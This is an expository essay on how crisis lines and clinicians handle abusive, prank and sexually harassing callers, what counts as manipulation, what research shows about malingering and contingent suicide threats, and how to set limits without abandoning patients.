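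When someone is obviously pranking the line, for example by giggling through an absurd story, the counselor explains how pranks harm the service, invites the person to come back if they ever need help, and ends the conversation. If a story is plausible but doesn't add up, the counselor gently explores the inconsistencies before openly raising the suspicion of a prank, and offers to talk about what really prompted the contact. The guidance also covers scammers who try to get personal information, often by repeatedly asking for various staff members for vague reasons. Counselors tell them they have reached a crisis line and pass their number to a supervisor.

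Swatting is a false emergency report that endangers someone other than the caller. The caller claims that this person is about to commit violence or suicide, hoping that armed police will go to their address. The counselor has to treat the information as real while watching for signs of a hoax. She should try to get the caller to contact 911 directly. If the caller refuses, she should consider whether their reasons make sense and consult a supervisor if she doubts the report. The 988 Lifeline's suicide safety policy requires a supervisor to review every use of emergency services, ideally within 72 hours. These reviews might expose a pattern of hoaxes, but only after police have been sent to the first victim.

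### Why 988 centers can't block anyone

Vibrant and SAMHSA, the federal agency that funds 988, prohibit centers from blocking or banning anyone from the line by phone, chat or text. They explain that someone may later use the same number in a real crisis. That person could be the abusive caller, a partner or child who shares the phone, or a stranger who gets the number after the account closes.

Blocking a caller at the wrong moment could contribute to a death, whereas an abusive call that gets through takes a few minutes of a counselor's time and causes some distress. For a single call, the case for a ban on blocking is strong. It gets weaker when one person calls hundreds of times, because the distress accumulates and other callers wait. Weighing these harms properly would require knowing how often people who abuse the line later contact it in danger, and there don't seem to be any published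 figures. Lifeline Australia, by contrast, can block repeat offenders for a period, according to a volunteer whom SBS interviewed.

As a milder option, the 988 Lifeline lets centers whose phone systems allow it send an abusive caller to a recorded message once a counselor has established that the caller is not at risk. The message says that the caller is misusing the line and should call 911 in an emergency. Before a center adopts this measure, it has to work with the Lifeline to confirm that it has tried everything else.

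PATH has used such a recording since May 2023. If someone keeps calling after a warning, the center puts the number on a list for 24 hours, and counselors can then transfer the calls to the recording. A counselor still answers each call and asks about risk first, so a caller who truthfully says he is suicidal reaches a person who can help. This is the main difference from a block, but it also weakens the protection for staff, since the counselor may have to listen to more abuse before she can transfer the call.

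According to NPR, PATH's recorded message firmly asks people to stop calling because they are interfering with legitimate calls. Someone who takes that literally might not call in a later crisis. It would be safer to tell callers to stop the behavior but that they can come back if they need help, as 988 counselors do with pranksters.

### Callers who say they are suicidal to keep a counselor on the line

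Lantz told NPR that some repeat abusers knew about the mandatory questions and used them to trap her, saying they were suicidal while they masturbated. Daisy described the same tactic to Side Effects Public Media.

An abusive caller who is not in danger can keep a counselor on the line by saying he is suicidal. If he denies any risk, she can warn him and hang up. If he says he is suicidal, she has to carry out the full risk assessment, and he can drag out every answer. The same rule keeps abusive callers who are in danger from losing help.

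It is hard to say how common this is, because the accounts come from two former employees of one center, and Lantz said she couldn't tell whether their claims were true. A man who uses the phone for sexual gratification can also be suicidal. The counselors' objection is still serious, because even rare calls of this kind leave someone unable to refuse sexual harassment at work.

Six former counselors sued three individuals and Rocky Mountain Crisis Partners, which ran Colorado's 988 center until August 2024. Justia's court docket, *Ehrlich et al v. Rocky Mountain Crisis Partners et al* (2024), gives the filing date as August 2, 2024, and lists the case as a civil rights employment dispute. The plaintiffs allege that the center made it far too complicated to end calls. One of them, Myriah Montoya-Gallegos, said that a supervisor listened to a man masturbating on her call, refused to let her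 hang up and told her to redirect him to his emotions. The center denies the claims and says its protocols let staff set a limit and end such calls.

If her account is accurate, the supervisor was asking for only half of redirection. Asking such a caller how he feels, without naming the behavior and telling him to stop, lets him keep a sympathetic counselor on the line for as long as he wants. It would also conflict with the 988 Lifeline's guidance that counselors should not have to endure ongoing abuse and should feel able to end it.

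Better training might help with some of this. CrisisCrowd's *Study Report* found in a 2023 survey of 47 US crisis counselors that some thought their training covered abusive calls and chats too lightly. But one respondent, quoted by Side Effects Public Media, argued that setting boundaries achieves little when abusers face no real consequences. State and local laws punish repeated misuse of 911, and 911 centers can locate callers, while 988 counselors normally see only a phone number. Some 988 counselors want similar laws for their line. These might deter abusers but could also frighten people who already worry that calling 988 will bring the police.

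### The Samaritans' "Brenda line"

The Samaritans once tried giving sexual callers a separate service. Chad Varah, the vicar who founded the charity, believed that even these callers deserved someone's time. Volunteers could pass obscene calls to women who had agreed to take them and who went by the name Brenda. The name came from the Brent branch, which originally received the calls, according to the BBC's *The unsung 'Brendas' who answered obscene helpline calls*.

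A manual helped the women decide which callers were "befriendable" and which they could not help. It described several kinds of caller, from boys calling as a joke to older men who were afraid of women. Karen Theilade, who volunteered in Wales in 1980, remembered a caller asking an older colleague what she was wearing. The colleague replied only that it had been a very hot day. Theilade thought her colleague had listened kindly without encouraging him.

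The BBC dates the start of the "Brenda system" to 1958, whereas Samaritans' *feedback on historic service* places it in the 1970s and 80s. Both give 1987 as the year it ended. A text on the system by Varah, which the Wellcome Collection's *Samaritans (Organization)* catalog tentatively dates to the 1970s, doesn't settle when it began.

Many volunteers had come to think the line gratified callers rather than helping them. Varah disagreed but could not show that callers benefited, because they were anonymous. Unlike the 988 counselors, the women had consented, but Theilade later learned that many felt ashamed or embarrassed about the work. The charity now says the line should not have existed.

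For a time after 1987, some Samaritans volunteers tried to redirect sexual callers. One told The Independent that they explained to such a man that he needed to talk about his feelings instead of using the volunteers to excite himself. Samaritans now trains volunteers to end these calls promptly, often at once if the misuse is clear.

### Three hard contacts

Suppose a woman calls 988 and shouts that the last counselor was useless, that this one will be too, and that her husband has left and nobody cares. The call is mildly abusive, but most of it is distress. The 988 rules work well here. The counselor lets her shout, responds to what she said about her husband, and asks about suicide early. If the counselor reads out the list of options in the first minute, the caller will probably feel brushed off again. The counselor can ignore the insult unless insults become the point of the call. If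 the caller turns out to be safe and does nothing but insult the counselor, the counselor can warn her and then hang up.

The rules work much less well when a man makes sexual remarks, is told they are unacceptable, says he is suicidal and then continues the remarks. 988 Lifeline does not specify in its abuse guidance how long a counselor must keep trying to assess someone who won't answer the questions. Hanging up could leave a suicidal man without help, but staying on the line may give him the sexual gratification he called for. Sending the police because he is offensive would also be wrong, since counselors can send them without his consent only if they believe he is at imminent risk.

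The counselor could tell him that she will talk about his suicidal thoughts but not while he continues, and then ask specific questions about intent and capability. If he answers them, she has an unpleasant but useful assessment. If he ignores them, a supervisor should take over. Lines for Life has let counselors transfer abusive calls to supervisors since 2020. A transfer lets the man keep getting help without continuing to use the counselor, and the supervisor can decide whether there is enough reason to act on his claim. But a supervisor has to be free, and finding one may be hardest at night, when Lantz found abusive calls more frequent. The Veterans Crisis Line has its own rules for disconnecting, but a 988 center without a spare supervisor needs to decide in advance what its counselors may do.

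The last case is a teenager who phones with an absurd story while friends laugh in the background. 988 Lifeline tells counselors that someone who plays a prank today may call in a crisis tomorrow. Children's helplines have long said much the same. The UK's Childline views pranks as a way of testing the service, and says some children want to find out whether counselors will respect them even if they say the rudest things. It also says many young people have told counselors or other users that they used to prank the line. Childline wants counselors to be patient with every contact so that children will think of it when they need help.

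The evidence that children use prank calls to test counselors before disclosing abuse is suggestive at best. Childline's evidence comes only from pranksters who call back. City Press' *Child Protection Week* reported that roughly 401,350 children a year test the counselors at a South African helpline before disclosing abuse. But the helpline received 401,347 calls in total, so the newspaper seems to have counted every call as a test by a different child.

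A child helpline in Fiji logged 2,440 of 4,000 calls in one year as pranks and 831 as genuine. Its operator told Fijivillage that counselors had reclassified some pranks as genuine after winning the caller's confidence, though Fijivillage didn't report how many. No study seems to have followed young pranksters to see whether a kind response makes them more likely to seek help later.

Emmison and Danby (2007) studied how counselors at Kids Help Line in Australia handle calls that might be tests. The counselors usually hinted at their suspicion while responding respectfully, and rarely challenged the caller outright. This kept them from accusing a child who was telling the truth.

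Weak evidence is probably enough to justify courtesy, because being courteous takes so little time. But on a line where three in five calls are pranks, that time adds up, so the counselor should be brief as well as kind. Children also need to know that a test call can have consequences, because Childline accepts what a caller tells it and may have to pass on a story about someone in danger even if the child made it up.

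A 988 counselor who gets a prank call from a teenager still has to ask him about suicide. If he laughs and says no, she can explain that other people need the line and tell him he can call again if he is ever in trouble. If he stops laughing when she asks, she has a good reason to keep him talking.

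## What clinicians mean by manipulation

A clinician who calls a patient manipulative is making a claim about the patient's intentions. The 988 counselors who suspected callers of inventing suicidal thoughts to prolong the call were making the same kind of claim. Such claims are sometimes right, but nobody can observe another person's intentions directly, and clinicians often have little to go on except how the patient made them feel.

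### What has to be true of a manipulative act

Manipulation means influencing someone by deception or pressure to get what they would not otherwise give. An act counts as manipulative only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The person wants someone else to do or believe something.
- The person uses deception or pressure instead of asking openly or giving honest reasons.
- The person is at least partly aware of both the aim and the means.

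A man who has no thoughts of suicide but tells a nurse that he does, to get a bed for the night, is manipulating her. If he instead says that he has nowhere to sleep and begs for the bed, he isn't manipulating her, even if she finds him much harder to refuse.

Awareness is the condition clinicians most often drop, as when they speak of "unconscious manipulation." If a patient doesn't know what they are doing, the phrase describes only their effect on other people, and it makes little sense to blame them for deceit. But awareness can be partial. A patient may have noticed that crying gets a quicker response and make some use of this without having a definite plan.

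Manipulativeness is not a criterion for diagnosing borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves intense, unstable emotions and often repeated self-harm. Yet the nursing researcher Len Bowers observed in 2003 that manipulation comes up so often in talk about these patients that one might mistake it for the main problem they pose. In *What is manipulative behavior, anyway?* (2006), the philosopher Nancy Potter points out that clinicians use the word about these patients in many different senses, nearly always as a criticism, and that people outside clinics don't call similar behavior manipulative. For example, most people would say that an employee who mentions a rival job offer to get a raise is negotiating, even though the employee is also applying pressure.

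Clinicians have used the word "manipulation" for lying, threats, bullying, physical violence, setting staff against each other and cultivating a special relationship with one of them. Potter quotes a 1980 complaint about patients who tried to "manipulate" an interviewer into going along with their wishes, asked irrelevant questions, changed chairs, refused to answer and were sarcastic. These patients were being difficult, but quite openly.

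Potter accepts that some patients with the diagnosis are manipulative but thinks much of their behavior has a better explanation. Potter also thinks clinicians mix moral disapproval with clinical judgment, and that they should say whether they consider the behavior a symptom or simply wrong.

In a 2009 book, Potter proposed a working definition of manipulation. Roughly, a manipulative person dramatizes their needs or emotions in a way designed to play on a weakness they see in someone else, and so gets what they want indirectly. The other person senses the exaggeration but feels trapped anyway. The definition requires intent, which seems right. Including the other person's feelings is riskier, because a helper can feel trapped by someone who isn't trying to manipulate them.

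In one psychiatrist's teaching example, a woman in her forties on a surgical ward refuses medication, attacks a nurse who tries to give it to her and demands special treatment. Most of the staff decide that she wants to manipulate or control them. When the psychiatrist interviews her, she explains that nobody would tell her what they were doing to her and that she just wanted to know. The nurse has every right to object to her aggression, but the staff are wrong about her motive. They could have dealt with much of the problem by explaining her treatment.

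### From feeling manipulated to judging intent

The psychologist Marsha Linehan, who created dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people with borderline personality disorder and persistent suicidal feelings, long objected to the word. She died on November 10, 2026, according to Aftab (2026), in *Marsha Linehan and Building a Profession Worth Practicing*. Her central objection was that clinicians infer intent from effect: the helper feels manipulated, so the patient must have meant it. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

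1. A patient threatens suicide as a session is about to end.
2. The clinician gives the patient more time than planned, and feels manipulated.
3. The patient benefits from the extra time.
4. So the patient made the threat in order to get the extra time.
5. So the patient was manipulating the clinician.

Statement 4 does not follow from the ones before it. People often benefit from things they did for some other reason. A child with a fever cries and gets her father's attention, but she is crying because she feels ill.

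If a patient gets extra time only after threatening suicide, the threats will probably become more frequent, even if the patient never plans one. The clinician can easily mistake this learned behavior for a strategy. In University of Washington Magazine's *UW professor takes new approach to preventing suicide*, Linehan describes a similar pattern in childhood. A child with a difficult temperament escalates, the family tries to suppress the emotion, and the child escalates further. An adult who grew up this way may have learned that people respond only to extreme statements.

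Statement 5 doesn't follow from statement 4 either. Even if the patient wanted more time, they may have wanted it because they were terrified of what they would do when left alone, and said so truthfully. Any report of mortal danger puts pressure on the clinician, but the patient may have been giving an honest reason for needing help rather than using the danger to pressure the clinician into staying.

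The clinician's feeling of being manipulated is also an unreliable sign of manipulation. The feeling depends on how tired the clinician is, what they already think of the patient and whether they are free to say no. Mishara and colleagues report that some helpline workers feel manipulated by frequent callers, though many of those callers have been suicidal.

Linehan also argued that calling these patients manipulative implies they are skilled at managing other people, when the opposite is true. *Borderline Personality Disorder and Manipulation* (Baxter, 2008) relays this argument from a book by the psychiatrist Blaise Aguirre. It seems partly right, because a skilled manipulator leaves the other person feeling generous, so clinicians who rely on feeling manipulated will tend to notice only the clumsy attempts. But the argument is about skill rather than intent, and a person can intend to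 manipulate others and do it badly.

### When patients do plan it

Some patients do plan to deceive. In one study, researchers asked 40 patients admitted to a large city hospital for suicidal thoughts or gestures to report anonymously whether they had faked or exaggerated symptoms. Four said they had. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be from about 3% to 24%, and some who had lied to get in may also have lied on the survey.

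Psychiatrists suspect deception much more often than that. For *Malingering in the Psychiatric Emergency Department* (2018), Rumschik and Appel had psychiatrists at one emergency program complete a questionnaire about each of 405 patients over a month. The psychiatrists suspected a third of the patients of malingering, which means faking or exaggerating symptoms for some outside benefit, and were strongly suspicious or certain about 20% of all patients. In that 20%, the symptom they most often thought false was suicidal thinking (58%), and the most common goal they suspected was admission (54%).

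These figures record what psychiatrists believed, and the study had no independent way to check who was faking. The Academy of Consultation-Liaison Psychiatry notes that some patients may have come in several times during the month. Because malingerers probably return more often, the study may overstate how common they are. *Do we know the mind of others* (Boberg et al., 2022) cites another American hospital where staff suspected 42% of patients of malingering. It contrasts such levels of suspicion with much lower estimates of how common malingering is, and urges doctors to be cautious about acting on suspicion.

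Some arithmetic supports their caution. Suppose one suicidal patient in ten is exaggerating, as in the small survey. Suppose also that a psychiatrist is a fairly good judge, and feels manipulated by 80% of those who exaggerate but only 20% of those who don't (both percentages are invented). Out of 100 patients, the psychiatrist will feel manipulated by 8 who are exaggerating and 18 who are sincere. The feeling roughly triples the probability that a patient is exaggerating, from 10% to 31%, but about seven in ten of the patients who arouse it are sincere, so a psychiatrist who acted on it alone would be wrong most of the time.

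However, ignoring deception can deprive other patients of care. Jacob Appel, an emergency psychiatrist in New York, argues in *Why psychiatrists should stop 'looking the other way'* (2019) that because beds and staff are scarce, impostors are "in essence, stealing care from the mentally ill." The essay later needed a correction because it had overstated an analysis based on several small studies. His argument about scarcity doesn't depend on that analysis, since a person who lies to get the last bed keeps someone else out of it even if very few people lie.

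Deception can also hurt the deceiver. *Malingering in Psychiatric Admission. Safety vs. Secondary Gain* (Chunarova, Migliaccio and Raai, 2026) warns that doctors may give patients who feign mental illness antipsychotic drugs, which can damage the heart and metabolism. The paper found no standardized guidelines for assessing malingering in psychiatric settings. Psychological tests exist, mostly for forensic use, but none can determine whether a patient is malingering without a clinical evaluation.

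Staff therefore need to be able to raise the possibility of deception, but they should do so on specific grounds, such as a patient giving two doctors incompatible accounts or later admitting that the story was untrue. Recording those facts, rather than just the word "manipulative", lets a colleague check the judgment.

### Suicide threats tied to a demand

Psychiatrists call a suicide threat tied to a demand, such as admission or housing, "contingent suicidality". For example, a patient might say they will kill themselves unless the hospital admits them.

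A statement like that could be a bluff. It could also come from someone who really intends to die and is using that as leverage. Or it could be a forecast, since a man facing another night on the street may honestly believe he won't survive it. Only the bluff is deceptive, and a clinician who stops asking questions after hearing "unless" will miss the other two possibilities.

Most of the long-term evidence comes from one group of patients at a US veterans' hospital. In *Seven-Year Outcomes of Patients Evaluated for Suicidality*, Lambert (2002) started from 1,381 psychiatric triage assessments between September 1993 and August 1994 and identified 137 patients who had come in acutely suicidal. He classed 45 as contingently suicidal, meaning they had either linked a threat to the decision about admission or acknowledged, once in the hospital, that they had exaggerated to get in. He classed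 the other 92 as noncontingent.

At six months, the groups did not differ significantly in deaths or serious attempts. In *Characteristics and Six-Month Outcome of Patients who use Suicide Threats*, Lambert and Bonner reported that attempts were uncommon in both groups and argued that doctors should not substitute a hospital stay for solving social and legal problems. When Lambert checked the records again in November 2000, the groups had diverged.

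| Outcome after about seven years | Contingent (45 patients) | Noncontingent (92 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed or highly suspected suicide | 0 | 10 (11%) |
| Death from any cause | 2 (4%) | 18 (20%) |
| Serious suicide attempt, not fatal | 4 (9%) | 17 (18%) |

The difference in suicides is probably not just luck. If the ten deaths had fallen at random among the 137 patients, there would have been less than a 2% chance that none were in the contingent group. Lambert concluded that the distinction has some predictive value, though he called the findings tentative.

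The absence of suicides among these 45 people is weak evidence that their risk was low. It is compatible with a true risk of about 6% over seven years, which would be far higher than in the general population. Four of the 45 also made an attempt serious enough to put them in the hospital, and this was the group that a skeptical doctor would be most tempted to send away.

Lambert may also have missed deaths. He relied on the medical center's records, which included only the deaths the center learned of. The contingent patients were more likely to be homeless, unmarried and in legal trouble, so they were probably harder to trace. Lambert acknowledges that this could have led to an undercount.

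Noncontingent patients also more often had major depression, while contingent patients more often had substance dependence or antisocial personality disorder. Tying a threat to a demand may therefore have been a marker for diagnosis, and a doctor might learn little from it about a depressed patient who does the same.

Lambert describes the contingent threats as "designed to gain hospital admission," but his criteria did not require that intent. A patient qualified by making a statement linked to the admission decision. The group therefore included both people who confessed to exaggerating and people who may have been sincere, and he did not report their outcomes separately. He suspected that contingency was a matter of degree.

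A larger and more recent study covered malingering instead of contingent threats. It included 4,710 visits to a psychiatric emergency service, 236 of which ended in a diagnosis of malingering. None of the patients with that diagnosis died by suicide within a year of discharge, compared with 16 of the others, or 0.4%. This is consistent with Lambert's result but adds very little support for it, because at a rate of 0.4% one would expect fewer than one suicide among 236 visits even if the diagnosis made no difference.

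In the same study, a malingering diagnosis was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of a return visit for self-harm within a year, after adjustment for other differences. The range of uncertainty was wide (1.4 to 4.7), and the researchers had self-harm data for only 129 of the malingering visits. Still, a doctor who takes "malingering" to mean "safe to ignore" would be making a serious mistake about these patients.

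At most, the data suggest that patients who make contingent suicide threats may be less likely, as a group, to die by suicide over the following years. An emergency room doctor has to judge one person's risk over the next few days, and the data do not justify treating that risk as lower because the threat is contingent. The studies also followed people who had received at least an assessment, and often more, so they can't show what would happen if clinicians stopped assessing anyone who attached a demand to a threat.

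The data do support the narrower conclusion that admission can be the wrong response even to a genuine suicide threat. *Beyond risk*, a paper on hospitalization for suicidal people, argues that admission does not appear to prevent suicide. It cites a meta-analysis that put the suicide rate in the three months after discharge at about 100 times the global average, and about 200 times for patients admitted for suicidal thoughts or attempts. These patients were already at very high risk, so the figures don't show that the stay caused harm, but they do show that a person can leave the hospital still in great danger. If a patient is suicidal because he has lost his home, finding him somewhere to live may help more than a few nights on a ward.

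Current methods cannot predict which patients will die by suicide. According to *Suicidality in Borderline Personality Disorder*, a review of the research, algorithms based on risk factors fail because most people who fit the profile never kill themselves. The review also argues that dramatic threats from patients with the disorder do not necessarily justify the alarm they cause, since many of these patients think about suicide for months or years and most survive. That is a good argument against panic and automatic admission, but clinicians still have to do the assessment because some of these patients do die.

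### How the label changes care

Doctors act on their suspicions that patients are faking. In Rumschik and Appel's study, they admitted only 4% of the patients they strongly suspected, or about three people out of 80. They usually discharged these patients at once and kept those they suspected less strongly for observation. Even so, among suspected patients, those who seemed to be faking suicidal thoughts were more likely to be admitted than those who seemed to be faking something else. Doctors are apparently more cautious about turning patients away when a mistake could lead to a death.

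Clinicians find it harder to hedge their opinion of a patient once the whole ward shares it. *From behind the couch*, an essay on the word "manipulation," describes Pamela, a patient who severely harmed herself, went back to her room and did it again ten minutes later, despite being under continuous observation. At the next day's handover, staff called her manipulative and deceitful, and complained that she was "using up a bed." She may well have deceived the people watching her, but someone who does that to injure herself is in obvious danger, and the staff were discussing her character instead.

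According to the essay, the word mostly expresses dislike. Staff seldom use it for patients with psychosis or severe classic depression, and tend to reserve it for those with addictions, personality disorders or less typical depression. If staff were responding only to deception and pressure, diagnosis would not predict so well who gets the label.

Treatment also differs by diagnosis. *Suicide risk, personality disorder and hospital admission* analyzed 71,707 contacts with mobile psychiatric emergency teams in the Netherlands from 2007 to 2016. Suicidal patients with a personality disorder were less likely to enter the hospital voluntarily than other suicidal patients (37% against 46%), whatever their level of risk. At moderate or high risk, the two groups were equally likely to be admitted involuntarily. The gap in voluntary admissions could reflect prejudice or a considered belief that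 hospital stays do these patients little good. The study did not measure whether anyone thought the patients were manipulative.

In a 1978 essay on patients whom doctors dread, the psychiatrist James Groves called one group "manipulative help-rejecters". These patients keep coming back to report that the treatment has failed. Groves thought they were less interested in a cure than in keeping the doctor, and recommended regular appointments so that they would not have to stay ill to be seen. He also wanted doctors to admit their dislike to themselves and treat it as information about the patient. The advice is humane, but the label rests on the same inference that Linehan criticized. A patient whose treatments keep failing may want to keep the doctor, or may have an illness that the treatments don't fix.

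A label in an electronic medical record can follow a patient long after the visit that prompted it. Many US hospitals flag records to warn staff that a patient has been violent or threatening. These flags can protect staff from assault, but they also prime everyone who opens the record to expect trouble. In a 2023 study of emergency departments in a Philadelphia health system, Anish Agarwal and colleagues found that Black patients' records carried flags more often than white patients'. Comparing rates can't show how much of the difference comes from staff bias, because nobody has a neutral count of the incidents. To measure that bias, researchers would need to compare how often staff flag Black and white patients for the same conduct.

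Suspicion of malingering may follow a similar pattern. A chart review at an urban emergency department compared 57 psychiatric patients whom staff suspected of malingering with 195 who had come in on the same dates. The suspected patients were more likely to be Black, though that difference only just reached statistical significance. The evidence was much stronger that they were more likely to be homeless and to use the department frequently. Homeless people have more to gain from a bed, so some of the suspicion may be accurate. But staff who treat homelessness as a sign of lying will doubt the people who most need somewhere to go. About three-quarters of the suspected patients had a psychiatric diagnosis, so most were ill whether or not they had exaggerated.

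A label can also produce the behavior it describes. Potter reports research in which carers who saw patients with borderline personality disorder as manipulative had less empathy for them. A patient who gets a cool response to an ordinary request may make the next one more desperately, and staff will then take her desperation as proof that she is manipulative. This is less likely when notes record what she said and did instead of passing on a judgment of her. From "Said she would kill herself if discharged; would not answer questions about intent," the next doctor can learn what happened and what is still unknown.

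### "If you hang up I will kill myself"

Suppose a patient phones a clinic in the evening. After half an hour, the clinician says they need to finish soon, and the patient replies, "If you hang up I will kill myself."

The threat serves to make hanging up very hard. It is also a claim about what the patient will do, which may be true or false whatever purpose the threat serves. Clinicians get into trouble when they conclude from the pressure that the danger is fake, or when they are so convinced of the danger that they think they can never end the call.

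She can avoid both mistakes by staying on the line for now and treating the threat as information about risk. She might say, "I'm not hanging up while we work out how safe you are. What do you think would happen after we finished?" That invites the patient to describe the next few hours, which she most needs to know about. Then, without mentioning motives, she asks whether the patient intends to act on the threat, whether they have the means, and what has kept them alive until now.

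Next, she and the patient make a plan that doesn't depend on her staying on the phone. They settle who can be with the patient tonight, which crisis line the patient will call if things get worse, and when the clinic will phone tomorrow. She says the call will end once the plan is in place. If she believes the patient is likely to act very soon and can't or won't help prevent it, she sends emergency help.

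If the threat was sincere, the patient has been properly assessed and has support for the night. If it was a bluff, the clinician has spent perhaps 15 minutes on a plan the patient didn't need, but the threat hasn't kept the call going indefinitely. Accusing the patient of manipulation would be worse in both cases, because a sincere patient might hang up and a bluffing one would only have to insist that the threat was real.

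The plan's weakness is that the patient gets extra attention straight after a threat and may learn that threats work. The clinic can reduce this problem by offering the same safety check and next-day call to patients who report suicidal thoughts without making threats. Dialectical behavior therapy goes further by having the therapist and patient agree in advance on terms for such calls.

The hardest case is a patient who answers every question with the same threat, so that the clinician can't assess the risk. The refusal to answer is weak evidence of bluffing, because people also refuse when they are ashamed, drunk or afraid of the police. The clinician should bring in a colleague while she keeps the patient talking, and look for other evidence, such as a recent attempt in the patient's chart or something the patient said earlier in the call.

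## Setting limits without abandoning the person

A clinician who ends a late call after she and the patient have agreed on a safety plan has set a limit. If she had hung up at the first threat, when the patient had nobody else to call, she would have abandoned them. The patient loses her company for the night in both cases, so the difference is what help they can still get.

A limit restricts how someone gets help, while abandonment leaves them no workable way to get help they still need. A dentist who retires after finding new dentists for her patients hasn't abandoned them, and neither has a counselor who hangs up on a giggling teenager who has told her he is safe.

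Most disputes are about what counts as "workable." Almost any helper can name another service, but the person may have no phone, no money or no way to get there tonight. The same rule can therefore be a limit for one patient and abandonment for another. If a clinic starts requiring appointments booked by phone, most patients will only be annoyed, but a homeless patient without a phone will no longer be able to get in.

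### What doctors owe a patient they want to drop

Medical ethics allows doctors to stop treating a patient under certain conditions. The American Medical Association (AMA) ethics opinion *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022) requires a doctor who is considering withdrawing from a case to tell the patient early enough for them to find another doctor, and to help transfer care when appropriate. The opinion doesn't specify a number of days. Two weeks may be plenty for a patient in a city with many family doctors but far too little for a rural patient who needs a psychiatrist. In its list of patients' rights, the AMA also says that doctors who stop treatment a patient still needs should give reasonable help in arranging an alternative.

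Lagay (2001), in *Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect*, summarized two older AMA opinions under which doctors could choose whom to serve, but had to respond as best they could in an emergency and could not neglect a patient once they had taken on the case. A crisis line that promises to answer everyone has given up most of its freedom to choose whom it serves.

State regulators have turned these principles into rules about notice. In Texas, a doctor who ends care without reasonable notice has abandoned the patient, according to *Patient-Physician Relationship*, HCMS's guidance page for doctors there. How much notice is reasonable depends partly on the patient's behavior. The Oregon Medical Board's *Ending the Patient Physician Relationship* (2008, amended 2022) allows as little as one day's notice for patients who are significantly disruptive, threatening or dangerous to staff.

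The Oregon exception is understandable, since a receptionist shouldn't have to spend weeks near a man who has threatened to hurt her. But few patients can find a new psychiatrist in a day. Even if a doctor gives notice that a regulator considers reasonable, the patient could be left with nobody unless a colleague agrees to take urgent calls in the meantime. Regulators probably use notice as a proxy for access to other care because they can check the date on a letter more easily than whether another doctor would have accepted the patient.

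A crisis counselor can't give days of notice to someone she may never speak to again, but before she hangs up she can warn the caller, ask about immediate danger and say where else to get help. These steps take a few minutes and serve much the same purposes.

### Disruptive patients at veterans' hospitals

Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can't just drop a difficult patient, because many have a legal right to care. Under a 1973 regulation, staff could discipline such patients, for example by withholding passes to leave the hospital. A separate rule on disturbances provided only for arrest and removal. The VA's *Responding to Disruptive Patients* (2010) replaced the disciplinary approach with the regulation that is now 38 CFR 17.107.

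Under this regulation, a hospital's chief of staff may restrict the time, place or manner of a patient's care if the patient's behavior has endangered other people, could endanger them, or could otherwise interfere with the safe care of another patient. The order has to be in writing, with the facts and the reasons. It must be "narrowly tailored" to the behavior and avoid undue interference with the patient's care. The chief of staff must also consider whether the behavior comes from the patient's fears, preferences or perceived needs. The permitted restrictions include:

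- setting the hours for nonemergency outpatient care
- providing care in a particular room, such as one near an exit, or at a particular site
- choosing which staff will treat the patient
- requiring a police escort
- allowing staff to end a visit immediately if the patient behaves in certain ways

The patient gets a copy of the order and has 30 days to appeal to a regional director, who must decide within another 30. The order stays in force during the appeal. Whatever the restrictions, the hospital still offers all the care the patient is entitled to.

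Suppose a man with diabetes has twice shoved a nurse in a crowded waiting room. The chief of staff sets a limit by ordering him to come on Tuesday mornings, with an escort, to a room near the exit, and by allowing staff to end the visit if he raises a hand to anyone. He will probably resent this, but he still gets his treatment.

Now suppose the order sends him to another VA clinic 150 miles away and he has no car. The rules allow the hospital to restrict him to a particular site of care, and the second clinic is willing to treat him, but he can't get there. For him, this order comes close to abandonment, even though the hospital hasn't formally withdrawn any care. He could argue on appeal that the order interferes unduly with his care, but he might go without treatment for a month while he waits for a decision.

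Letting a nurse end a visit immediately is less harsh than it looks, because the hospital still has to treat the patient. Separating what one helper may refuse from what the whole service may refuse resolves much of the conflict between protecting staff and caring for patients, but it works only if the service has someone else to send in.

The regulation sets no schedule for reviewing an order, which may last until the patient meets its conditions. A patient who has calmed down could therefore remain under an old order because nobody has reviewed it. A neighboring regulation, which lets staff restrict certain rights of residents and inpatients, requires a practitioner to review each restriction at least every 30 days, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

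Hospitals have also had trouble telling patients about the orders, according to the VA's Office of Inspector General, which visited 45 facilities between November 2020 and August 2021. A patient who doesn't know about an order can't comply with it or appeal it. The inspectors were checking procedures, so their findings don't show whether restricted patients stayed in care.

Notification can also carry risks. An earlier VA OIG review found that staff were not telling patients about warning flags on their records, although policy then required it. In response, the department's violence prevention office decided to change the policy because telling patients could put clinicians at risk. The inspector general agreed that only patients whose care was restricted needed to know. This seems a fair compromise for a restriction on care, but it leaves some patients with a flag they can't contest.

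### Limits in dialectical behavior therapy

Linehan's dialectical behavior therapy gives patients unusually generous access to their therapists. Chapman (2019), in *Phone Coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, describes how patients can call between sessions for help using the skills they have learned. A woman who is furious after a breakup might call for help getting through the evening without hurting herself or going to her ex-girlfriend's home. The calls are short and practical. They are not meant to be a suicide prevention service, though some patients do call in a suicidal crisis.

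Linehan wrote in 1993 that suicidal patients must know they can call their therapist at any hour. Many therapists would refuse to offer phone coaching on those terms, and Chapman reports that many teams now let each therapist decide. He tells patients when he sleeps, that he almost never picks up the phone, and that he will try to call back within 24 hours. He also helps them plan for the hours when they can't reach him, including whom else to contact. His voicemail greeting gives callers instructions to contact a crisis line or emergency services in an emergency.

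Therapists in this tradition talk about "observing" limits rather than setting them. The therapist notices when a patient's behavior is becoming too much and says so, instead of fixing strict rules in advance. Chapman had a patient who called several times a week and thanked him warmly, but after a while Chapman felt a mild dread whenever the man's number appeared. When they discussed it in a session, they realized calling had become the man's main way of managing his emotions. They reduced the calls gradually while he learned other ways, much as the Melbourne model tapers calls from frequent callers.

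This approach treats the limit partly as a fact about the therapist. A therapist who says "I can't take more than two calls a week without becoming useless to you" isn't accusing the patient. Seeing the limit this way also gives her an honest reason to act before she is angry. Chapman has often seen therapists take on more calls than they could sustain, burn out, want to give up phone coaching and blame the patient for calling too much. A helper who never sets a limit may therefore be more likely to withdraw suddenly.

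The objection to observed limits is that patients can't know them in advance. A therapist who is exhausted in June may refuse what she allowed in March, when she was relaxed, and a patient who expects rejection will notice. Chapman's answer is for therapists to state their preferences to patients at the start. That helps, but it is partly a return to setting limits in advance.

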